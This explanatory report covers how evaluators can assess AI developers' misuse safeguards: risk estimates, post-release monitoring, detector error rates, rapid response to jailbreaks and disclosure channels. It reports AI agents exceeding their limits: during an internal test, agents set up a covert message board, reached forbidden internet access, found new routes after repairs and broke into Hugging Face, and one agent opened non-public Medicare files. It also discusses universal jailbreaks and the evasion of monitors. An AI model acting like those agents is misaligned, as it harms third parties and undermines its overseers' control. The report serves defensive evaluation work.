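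Critics can object that putting a guess through a formula doesn't make it evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people can't assign probabilities to some of the events that advanced AI might cause, and haven't imagined others. More careful estimates can't account for a route to harm that the model omits.

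An honest estimate of risk can span a wide range. Righetti estimates that individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic account for about 2,000 expected deaths a year at present. The figure rises to 14,000 if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning and nobody added further safeguards. His 90% range for that scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a spread of about 250 times. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median for the same scenario was 8,000, with a range from 550 to 250,000, or about 450 times. Their agreement is limited reassurance, because they all saw the same model and may share its errors.

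The 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI helped novices much less than forecasters had expected, was a rare chance to check guesses of this kind. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median virologist predicted a 40% success rate for novices with AI and the median superforecaster predicted 16%. The actual rate was 5.2%. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but a developer shouldn't assume that the people who know most about viruses will give the best estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 AI risk specialists, similarly warns that its participants' probability estimates may be less well calibrated than those of forecasters.

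The trial supports both sides of the dispute. Expert guesses about a central input were badly wrong, as critics would expect. But because the forecasters had committed to numbers, everyone could see the error. After the forecasters learned the results and saw each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak also moved closer together.

A developer could ask experts to estimate the overall risk instead of using the model. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain capabilities. This avoids the six assumptions, but an evaluator given only a single figure has no inputs to challenge and can't work out how an extra two hours per request would change the risk.

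Uncertainty in the model's inputs matters less for comparing safeguards than for checking whether risk is below a limit. In the worked example, safeguards that take four hours per request to evade remove two-thirds of the uplift whether there are ten attempts a year or 1,000, because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of the fraction. But both inputs affect whether the uplift is below the limit of 300. A claim that one safeguard is better than another therefore deserves more trust than a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable.

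Choosing pessimistic values doesn't fully solve the problem, because the safety margins multiply. If a developer triples its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and both success rates to be safe, the estimated uplift rises 27-fold. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly conservative evaluations would "cry wolf" and burden companies without good reason.

### When a qualitative judgement is enough

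A developer doesn't need the full risk model when the test results are clear enough. If getting past the safeguards takes more time than the AI's answers would save, attackers have no reason to use the AI. In the worked example, a week with the unguarded AI achieves as much as four weeks without it, so ten answers save three working weeks, or 12 hours each. If skilled testers needed 100 hours per answer, experts could be confident that the safeguards were adequate against this attacker without estimating how many attempts there would be or how much damage they would do.

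At the other extreme, if anyone can find a universal jailbreak in minutes, the developer should treat the model as unguarded. The developer then has to argue for release on other grounds that UK AISI recognises, such as a lack of dangerous capabilities.

The European Union's code of practice allows companies to express risk estimates in words, numbers or both, according to Ziosi and colleagues. It also requires a safety margin to allow for people getting around the safeguards. A verbal judgement still needs reasons that an outsider can check. One developer, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, says in its framework that current evaluations don't allow "a fixed set of quantitative metrics" to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so it relies on expert deliberation. The reviewers reply that the company should still publish the tests and thresholds it currently uses, so that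 others can predict when stronger safeguards would apply.

Numerical estimates are most useful between the extremes, when evading the safeguards takes roughly as much time as the model saves. Even then, the developer may be able to draw a firm conclusion from rough inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives a central estimate of $67.9 billion for the yearly harm that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add through cyber attacks if anyone could use it through a public API. The estimate depends on the researchers' own assumptions about how AI changes attacks and on the existing cost of cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that whole range of cybercrime costs, the estimate stays above their $1 billion reference point.

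Their result for access restricted to vetted users is less stable. It falls below the reference point with the central and low estimates of existing cybercrime, but can exceed it near the top of the range. It also depends on guesses about how well identity checks, monitoring and other safeguards keep attackers out. Keeping the result under 1 billion dollars with the central estimates would require those safeguards to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. An auditor could test whether a company achieves that reduction. For biological misuse, the same researchers found too little evidence to set any numerical threshold.

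## Assessing monitoring after release

Some attackers will pass a developer's identity checks and get past its classifiers, so the remaining risk also depends on whether the developer notices them afterwards. Monitoring means examining how people use a model after release. The developer can use it to find misuse that the classifiers missed, identify the accounts responsible and connect requests that look harmless individually.

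Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from the company's own security staff, but together they may point to an attack.

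Developers can look for misuse in four main ways.

| Kind of monitoring | What the developer examines | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Each exchange as it happens | Openly harmful requests and answers, in time to stop them | It can miss harm spread over several conversations |
| Later review of logs | Stored conversations | Jailbreaks that got past the live checks | The user already has the answer |
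| Account-level analysis | One user's activity over time, and links between accounts | Projects split into harmless-looking parts, and stolen accounts | Honest researchers can have unusual patterns too |
| Outside threat intelligence | Reports from victims, security firms, governments and other developers | Misuse that the developer's own systems missed | Somebody has to notice the misuse first |

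OpenAI monitors live use of GPT-5.6 in two stages, according to NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cyber security, and a model trained to reason about safety then examines them. In two versions of GPT-5.6, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

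Account-level analysis can also show that someone other than the owner is using an account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes misuse through credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour.

Evaluators have few settled methods for judging how well companies monitor AI systems after release. NIST (2026) calls the best practices, validated methods and common terminology for this monitoring "nascent", so evaluators should define each measure before they use it to compare companies.

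### Coverage and retention

The evaluator should start by listing every way to reach the model and which kinds of monitoring run on each, because even an accurate detector doesn't help where it doesn't run. For example, Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on its contractor platforms until April 2026.

Monitoring has to cover what a model does as well as what it writes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an early product that could operate a web browser, run commands on a computer and read files from services such as Google Drive. A monitor that read only the user's messages and the final answer would have missed most of that activity. Coverage can also vary by type of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, as the company's first general-purpose model with protections for high cyber capability.

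Many businesses get access to models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than directly from the developer. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets the same rules on all these channels for six of its most capable models, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. By default, prompts and answers are stored for at least 30 days, then deleted automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them longer.

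The rule is the same across channels, but the storage location differs. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the data stays with Amazon or Google when customers use those companies' own AI services. A successful test on Anthropic's platform therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic's detectors work equally well on logs held elsewhere.

The 30-day retention rule also has exceptions. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models for their own internal applications under zero data retention, a contract term that stops the developer from keeping prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic's live classifiers still check this traffic, but the company cannot review it later. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* adds that Anthropic chose not to impose the rule on the latest version of its Opus model.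 An evaluator should ask what share of traffic falls under each exception.

A detector can only connect conversations that have been retained. In an invented example, a weak detector flags half of all harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones, and staff investigate any account with three flags. A user who has ten harmful conversations has about a 95% chance of reaching three flags, compared with about one in 8,800 for a user who has ten harmless ones.

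If the ten harmful conversations take place two weeks apart, a 30-day window never contains more than three of them. The detector then has to flag three in a row, and the chance of that is only about 51%. The developer could raise the chance back to 95% by keeping a dated record of each flag after deleting the conversation, so an evaluator should ask exactly what the developer deletes.

Biological misuse may be slow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* cites OpenAI's finding that successful weaponization would probably require repeated requests over weeks or months. The paper takes this as a reason to think detection is feasible, but the developer's records have to go back far enough.

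The calculation assumes that flags are independent and that each person has one account. But a virologist's legitimate research may trigger the same detector every day, and an attacker with five accounts may never collect three flags on any of them. The Frontier Model Forum lists both problems among the limits of current monitoring.

### Recall on planted cases

Nobody has a complete list of real misuse to compare with a developer's alerts, so evaluators can't measure recall directly. They can instead plant conversations that resemble misuse and count how many the monitoring finds.

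The easiest method is to insert invented transcripts into the logs. This tests the detectors but not whether real conversations reach them, so it would not have revealed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where logging was also off. An evaluator can test the logging as well by using test accounts on each product as a customer would. The developer has to agree to this in advance, but the staff who review alerts shouldn't know which cases are tests or when to expect them.

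*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report published by GovAI, examines similar tests for a different purpose. Developers use AI monitors to review what their own agents have done and send suspicious activity to human reviewers. To test these monitors, OpenAI and Anthropic write transcripts of harmful actions and check whether the monitors flag them. The report recommends that companies publish:

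- the share of model activity that they monitor in each type of deployment
- the share of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection.

These measures would also work for customers' conversations. The second measure is more informative than the share of transcripts that the first monitor flags, because later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it.

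Planting more cases gives a more precise estimate of recall. If the monitoring catches 19 of 20, its measured recall is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. If it catches 190 of 200, the interval is about 91% to 98%. Even a large test is a poor guide to how well the monitoring catches real attackers if the planted cases are too obvious. The evaluator should therefore have people who know the threat write some of the cases, include projects spread over several weeks, and report recall separately for each kind of case.

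Replaying a known incident is easier than planting new cases, but it is a weaker test of whether a company would notice the next incident. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented its agents' attack on Hugging Face. That is useful evidence about one incident, but the company already knew what the attack looked like.

Stelling and colleagues point out that new attack methods can make safeguards inadequate even if the model hasn't changed, so evaluators also need to repeat these tests.

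### False alarms when misuse is rare

A detector can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model each day and 10 of them are harmful. A detector with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 9.5 harmful conversations on an average day. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,000 is correct.

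The developer can send these alerts to a slower, more careful detector. If that detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, about 100 false alarms and 8.6 true alerts remain, so staff find a harmful conversation in about one alert in 13. Adding the second detector lowers overall recall from 95% to 85.5% (95% × 90%) if the two detectors' errors are independent.

| | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share of harmful conversations caught |
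|---|---|---|---|
| Fast detector alone | 9.5 | about 10,000 | 95% |
| Fast detector, then careful detector | about 8.6 | about 100 | 85.5% |

For recall, independence matters little here. Depending on how much the detectors' misses overlap, together they catch between 85% and 90% of harmful conversations.

It matters far more for false alarms. The careful detector checks only conversations that the fast one has flagged, and many of these may come from virologists or security staff. Its false-positive rate on them could be much higher than the 1% it achieves on ordinary traffic. If it were 20%, about 2,000 false alarms a day would remain instead of 100. An evaluator should ask for the careful detector's false-positive rate on those flagged conversations.

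### From an alert to a decision

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the fast detector alone would require about 209 reviewers working eight-hour days. With both detectors, three reviewers could do the work. But if 2,000 false alarms remain, the developer needs about 42 reviewers, and a team of three would leave most alerts unread. The evaluator can check for a growing backlog by comparing the number of alerts with the number of decisions.

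Reviewers also make mistakes, especially if nearly everything they see is harmless. Evaluators can plant harmful conversations to measure how often reviewers dismiss them, and harmless conversations that look suspicious to measure how often reviewers would punish honest users.

The losses at each stage compound. Suppose monitoring covers 90% of traffic, the detectors together catch 85.5% of the harmful conversations in it, and reviewers correctly escalate 80% of those. The developer then acts on about 62% of harmful conversations, even though the first detector catches 95% of the ones it checks.

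The evaluator should measure delay from the harmful conversation to the decision, since an alert can wait in a queue for days. An average can hide such long waits, so the report should also state how long the slowest tenth of cases took. The acceptable delay depends on how quickly the harm in the threat model could follow.

Anthropic says that only a small set of approved reviewers can read retained conversations, for instance after an automated flag, and that a tamper-proof log records each access. An evaluator with access to both the log and the flags could compare them to see how many flagged conversations reviewers opened, and how quickly.

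Finally, the evaluator should follow a sample of alerts to their outcome. If reviewers confirm misuse but the account still works a week later, the monitoring has provided little protection. The most obvious response is to suspend the account. The Frontier Model Forum describes an experimental alternative in which the developer secretly gives a suspected attacker slower or less useful answers. But this could seriously mislead an honest researcher flagged by mistake, so a developer that uses it needs a particularly low false-positive rate.

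### Published figures and who checked them

Developers have published few figures on monitoring, and most come from their own tests.

| Result or claim | Who tested it | What outsiders still need |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's monitoring caught 94.8% of biological and 80.6% of cyber test cases | OpenAI | The false-positive rate |
| A monitor for internal agents flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged | OpenAI | How many harmful transcripts the employees missed |
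| Monitors for internal agents flag a reported share of planted attacks | Anthropic | How many of these attacks reach a human reviewer |
| Safeguards on public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Results on attacks the company didn't already know about |

Without a false-positive rate for GPT-5.6's monitoring, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many alerts its staff would have to review.

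The 100% agreement with employees sounds better but may be weaker evidence. If employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, a monitor can match them perfectly and still miss everything subtle. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders can't tell from the companies' public information how effective either company's monitoring of internal agents is overall.

Outsiders have tested some parts of companies' monitoring. UK AISI's testers could see the verdicts of GPT-5.6's monitoring system while they looked for jailbreaks, and METR staff found ways around both companies' monitors for internal agents. These exercises can expose weaknesses, but they don't estimate how much customer misuse a company catches. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators check whether monitors for internal agents cover the activity that matters and flag harm reliably,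 and whether staff escalate and review the flags properly.

### Privacy and zero retention

Customers have good reasons to object when a developer stores their conversations. Banks, hospitals and law firms may have legal duties that restrict who can see their records, and a large store of confidential conversations would be valuable to a thief. Axios reports that Anthropic expected its 30-day rule to be unpopular and acknowledged that it could hurt the business, particularly if competitors did not do the same.

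OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's related conversations. The content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's systems encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it.

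Anthropic has since moved in the same direction with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company released an early version in November. Customers must still keep their data for 30 days, but they can store it in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the data and alerts the customer and Anthropic, which can't see the conversation. An evaluator would need to know how much time can pass between scans.

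Both systems still allow automated detection but prevent the developer from checking an alert by reading the conversation. In the earlier example, about 12 false alarms remain for every true one even after the careful detector has run. Suspending every flagged account would mostly punish innocent customers, so the developer will often have to rely on the customer to investigate.

Relying on the customer to respond to alerts should work well if somebody has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants to stop the thief. It works badly if the attacker controls the customer's account or is the person who receives the alerts. OpenAI can still use its limited signal to decide whether to act against a customer, but an evaluator should ask how severe an alert must be before OpenAI acts without the customer's cooperation.

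Storing each customer's data separately could also make it harder to connect activity across customers. Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many sessions and accounts. If an attacker uses passwords stolen from several companies, a detector that reads one company's data at a time will catch only part of the attack.

Evaluators can still test these systems with planted cases. They could become customers and measure what share of those cases each system detects and how quickly, without reading anyone else's conversations. To estimate false alarms, they would need real customers to report how many alerts turned out to be harmless. Neither company's announcement includes a detection rate.

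OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model processes them. According to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report, the model processes them in isolated hardware with verifiable access controls. Planted cases would be especially useful there, because neither the developer nor the evaluator could inspect a sample of real traffic.

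These arrangements are for businesses. OpenAI's zero-retention terms don't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic kept conversations from its consumer plans before it introduced the 30-day rule. The conflict between privacy and detection therefore matters less for catching a lone novice with an ordinary account than for catching a dishonest employee, someone with stolen credentials or a skilled group posing as a business.

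### What a low number of misuse reports can mean

A developer that reports almost no serious misuse may have few attackers or may fail to notice them. The number of confirmed cases is roughly the number of real cases multiplied by the share that the whole process catches. Two confirmed cases in a month probably mean about three real cases if the process catches 62% of them, and about 100 if it catches only 2%.

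If a developer finds no cases of misuse in a month, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the expected number of cases at about 3/*s*, where *s* is the share of cases the developer catches and cases occur independently. That limit is about five cases a month if the developer catches 62% of them, but 150 if it catches 2%. A report of no misuse is therefore informative only if the developer also publishes a credible estimate of *s*. Planted cases can provide that estimate only if they resemble what real attackers do.

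Outside threat intelligence can also be used to estimate the share of misused accounts that monitoring catches. Suppose victims and security firms identify 20 misused accounts, and the developer's monitoring had already flagged 12 of them. This suggests that the monitoring catches about 60% of misused accounts. If it has found 30 in total, the real number is about 50.

This estimate assumes that outsiders and the developer find cases independently. But both are more likely to notice careless attackers, so the monitoring probably catches less than 60% and the real number is probably higher than 50.

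## Assessing rapid response

Monitoring reduces harm only if the developer acts on the results. Rapid response is the developer's ability to confirm a new failure, limit the damage, repair the safeguard and tell those affected in time. To judge whether a response is fast enough, an evaluator has to compare how long the developer takes with how long someone with a working jailbreak needs to cause harm.

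### Seven steps and a deadline

The evaluator needs a date and time for each step, because a single figure such as "fixed within a week" doesn't specify when the week began.

| Step | The step is complete when |
|---|---|
| Failure | Somebody first gets past the safeguard |
| Detection | An alert or an outside report reaches the developer |
| Confirmation | Staff have reproduced the failure and know roughly what it unlocks |
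| Containment | The jailbreak no longer gives harmful help, for instance because the developer has restricted access |
| Repair | The corrected safeguard runs on every affected product |
| Retest | New attacks of the same kind fail, and harmless requests still get answers |
| Notification | Victims, other developers and governments that need to act know about the failure |

The attacker has the model's help until the failure is contained, so the time from failure to containment has to be shorter than the time the attacker needs to get that help. If containment requires repairing the safeguard, the time to containment includes the repair and retest. Notification can happen alongside the other steps, and often should, because a victim can change passwords before the developer has repaired anything.

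In a hypothetical example, detection takes 12 days, confirmation two, and repair and retest four, with no other means of containment. The response takes 18 days in total, so an attacker who needs 15 days finishes first. Halving the detection time would cut the total to 12 days, which is fast enough, while halving the repair and retest time would cut it only to 16.

Containment also can't take back answers the attacker already has. If a project needs 20 answers and then a year of laboratory work, the developer has to cut off the help before the twentieth answer. After that, the developer can only help others stop the project, for example by reporting the user to the police.

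### Where the three months come from

In the example safety case, the developer allows itself one month to correct a dangerous deployment. Clymer and colleagues call this period arbitrary and use a simulation to check whether it is short enough. In the simulation, attackers start their projects at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Attackers partway through a project keep their progress and continue at the pace the unguarded model allows. Averaging many runs shows how the risk changes after the jailbreak appears.

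With the paper's example inputs, the risk crossed the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. A developer that restricted access within one month would stay below the limit, even if it never fixed the jailbreak. The risk takes time to rise because a jailbreak speeds up projects but doesn't complete them immediately.

Other inputs can give a much shorter delay. In the earlier worked example, ten people a year attempt some harm, and the developer limits uplift to 300 units a year. Safeguards that add ten hours to each request keep uplift at about 71 units a year. Suppose a universal jailbreak removes those ten hours, every attempt lasts at least a month, and a success counts on the day the attempt ends. The annual rate of uplift then rises by about 143 units for each week the jailbreak works. It passes the 300-unit limit after about 11 days and reaches about 680 after 30,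 so a one-month response would be far too slow.

The simulation assumes that the assistant behaves like the unguarded model once the safeguards fail, which is cautious. It also assumes that an attacker's pace depends only on the assistant and the attacker's current chance of success. Its third assumption, that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when, is the hardest to defend, because a widely shared jailbreak could attract newcomers. Newcomers would also need time, so they matter more if the response is slow. An evaluator should rerun the simulation with the shortest plausible project and the largest plausible number of newcomers, and compare the developer's measured response time with the result.

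The argument fails for harms that take only days, because the damage is done before the developer can fix the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. Cyber attacks can be especially fast. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours during the July 2026 attack. For a threat like this, the developer has to show that its safeguards prevent the first harmful answer or action, or that software can cut off access within minutes.

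### Repairs that stop more than the reported case

A developer can block the exact text of a reported jailbreak in minutes, but an attacker may be able to change the text just as quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues argued that developers should put more effort into responding quickly to new jailbreaks, since attackers had publicly broken even some of the best static defences within hours of release.

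The benchmark used six known types of jailbreak against three models, each protected by a classifier that screened requests. The researchers gave the defence between one and a few successful examples of each type, then measured how often new attacks of the same type succeeded, how often unseen variants succeeded, and how often the system refused harmless requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The harmful requests in the training attacks differed from those in the test attacks, so the defence couldn't succeed by memorising topics.

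All five defences tested used a language model to generate up to 1,000 imitations of the observed attacks of each type. The best defence retrained the classifier on these imitations together with harmless requests. After seeing one example of each type, it cut the success rate of attacks of the same types by 99.6% and of unseen variants by 93.6%.

Without the imitations, the two kinds of attack succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The researchers had set the classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate steady, so the improvement did not come simply from a stricter setting. But they acknowledge that the classifier had probably not seen this collection of conversations before, and that retraining may have helped partly by making it familiar with them.

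A second defence, which filtered text by matching patterns, did nearly as well as the best one on familiar attacks but much worse on variants. An evaluator who tested only the reported jailbreak could have rated the two about equally.

These results come from 2024 models, and the researchers chose the variants themselves, whereas a real attacker would keep adjusting to the repair. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method has since gone into production use, including in the stricter safeguards that Anthropic calls ASL-3. The paper also found that attackers can corrupt the repair process itself, so evaluators should ask how the developer checks the examples it trains on. Evaluators also still find jailbreaks despite fast repair, as UK AISI repeatedly did with GPT-5.6.

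An evaluator can test a repair on three sets of attacks: the reported jailbreak, variants written by people who haven't seen the repair, and a type of jailbreak that the developer left out of its training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) used the third approach on five types, putting every example of one type into the test set each time. A repair may reasonably fail this third test, which is the hardest, but the developer should then claim only that the repair blocks one class of jailbreak.

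Evaluators also need to test many variants. If none of 60 variants gets through, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5% by the rule of three, and that limit holds only if the variants resemble what attackers would write. Evaluators should also run the tests on each live product to catch faults in the software around the classifier.

The evaluator should then measure false positives again, because staff under pressure may choose a fix that also blocks harmless requests. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a fix that raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3% interrupts about 20,000 more harmless conversations daily. This second test should include many legitimate requests on the same subject as the jailbreak.

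### Two slow responses at OpenAI

Outsiders rarely see a dated, step-by-step account of a developer's response. The attack on Hugging Face is an exception, although it began with OpenAI's own agents during an internal cyber test rather than with a customer. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

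| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5–6 | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the compromised system offline and blocks the routes it knows about |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resume |
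| July 8 | Agents find new ways to communicate and to reach the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
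| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The July repairs show why variants matter. OpenAI closed the routes it had found, and the agents found others the day after the tests resumed. OpenAI also didn't act effectively on earlier warnings. It acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

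The measured detection delay depends on which event it is counted from. OpenAI detected the activity 11 days after its agents reached the internet and eight days after they breached Hugging Face's production systems. Fortune (2026), using dates from Hugging Face, puts the start of the attack at July 9, which makes the delay ten days. An evaluator should choose the starting event before seeing the dates, since a developer will prefer the latest event, which gives the shortest delay.

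Hugging Face itself contained the attack on its systems two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's agents then spent nearly a week attacking OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster there. Only the developer can stop the agents, because a victim can only block them from its own systems.

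OpenAI also needed the victim, Hugging Face, to help confirm the incident. Willison recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach on July 16 without realising that its own agents were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. This led OpenAI to realise that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

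Outside investigators could check only part of this timeline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning, nearly all from July 7 to 13. These records let METR reconstruct how the attack developed, and they support Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on July 13. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its planned repairs, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's network. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. METR's investigation therefore provides no independent evidence about how well OpenAI responded.

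In another case, notification took much longer. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the event. It took OpenAI at least 44 days to find out and at least ten more to tell the government. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, while the second depended on how quickly OpenAI decided to tell the people affected.

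Both cases test how OpenAI responded to what its agents did on their own, not to a customer's misuse. In the Hugging Face case, the agents ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, so the 11 days can't be used to estimate how long OpenAI would take to notice a jailbreak on ChatGPT. The cases are more informative about the steps that depend on people, such as passing a warning to the right manager, deciding to stop something and telling a victim. A jailbreak by a customer would require similar decisions, though perhaps from different staff.

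### Drills and the authority to restrict access

An evaluator can use drills to measure these steps before an incident happens. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before release. Surprise drills are more informative than announced ones because staff can't prepare for them. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits, made at the evaluator's discretion, as one option for embedded assessment.

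To test rapid response with a drill, the evaluator needs a universal jailbreak that the red team has found and the developer has not yet fixed. One senior person at the developer knows about the drill and can stop it. A tester uses the jailbreak from an ordinary account, on requests agreed beforehand, and the evaluator records when the developer completes each step of its response. In a second drill, the tester reports a jailbreak through the public channel. This lets the evaluator time the steps after detection even if the developer's monitoring would have missed the jailbreak.

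At least one drill should start outside working hours, since the breach of Hugging Face began on a Saturday. The evaluator should also include a case with ambiguous evidence, because an obvious emergency would not test the kind of judgement OpenAI's on-call staff had to make on June 27. They had linked an alert to the cyber test but judged that the test could continue.

Containment requires a named person who can restrict access without first calling a meeting, and a deputy for when that person is unavailable. The evaluator should ask both of them what evidence would make them act, and check that their answers agree. If they can only shut down the whole product, they will probably hesitate because honest customers would lose access too. A developer that can suspend one feature, one topic or one access tier can act on weaker evidence. The drill should use these controls, at least on a small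 share of traffic, to confirm that they work.

A few successful drills are limited evidence that a developer can respond quickly. A developer that meets its deadline in ten out of ten independent drills could still have a long-run failure rate of about one in four. The evaluator should therefore report the slowest result and the cause of each delay, as well as the number of passes.

Evaluators who already work inside the company can also shorten the investigation after an incident. Charnock and colleagues note that these evaluators may already know the systems and have the necessary legal agreements. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on July 29, nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack.

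### Getting an outsider's finding to the right team

Many people who find jailbreaks are researchers or hobbyists who don't want to cause harm. If they can report a jailbreak easily, the developer may learn of it before an attacker uses it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, argue that reporting is hard at most companies. Their article is an opinion piece, and both writers have a stake in the matter. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But many of their claims concern written terms that anyone can check. The table shows the situation as they described it in August 2026.

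| Channel | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | People the company accepts | A confidentiality agreement covers all findings, with no outside disclosure without consent |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Unpaid, with no confidentiality agreement; researchers can publish after coordinating the timing, and can tell other affected developers |
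| Google's feedback buttons and legal form | Any user | No way to describe the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | No stated process |

Barton-Cooper used the last of these channels in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One case doesn't establish how the company usually responds, but evaluators can repeat the test. They could have someone without personal contacts at the company report a real finding through each public channel, then record how long the company takes to send a human reply and to fix the problem.

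Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Results from the 2024 benchmark support this claim for known types of attack. Even if a full repair takes months, the developer needs to know about the jailbreak to contain it.

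The gap between cyber and biological reporting is harder to justify. Anthropic opened its cyber channel after the US government reportedly caused a suspension of access to Fable 5 over the model's cyber capabilities, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the gap to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. A better reason for some of the secrecy is that a report on biological misuse may contain answers that remain dangerous after the repair. That justifies keeping the prompts and answers confidential, but not stopping a researcher from telling a government or another developer whose model has the same weakness, or from saying publicly, after the repair, that the weakness existed and took six weeks to fix.

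Confidentiality agreements can slow other companies' response to a jailbreak. If it works on three companies' models and the researcher is allowed to tell only one, the other two have to discover it themselves. The Frontier Model Forum has an arrangement for its members to share such information, but outsiders don't know how much they use it.

Researchers also need legal protection. Companies' promises not to take legal action against good-faith security researchers may not cover jailbreak testing, because many security programmes explicitly exclude it. An evaluator should check whether the terms clearly protect someone who tests in good faith, reports promptly and doesn't share the dangerous content. Developers also have a legal reason not to acknowledge a report, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them later.

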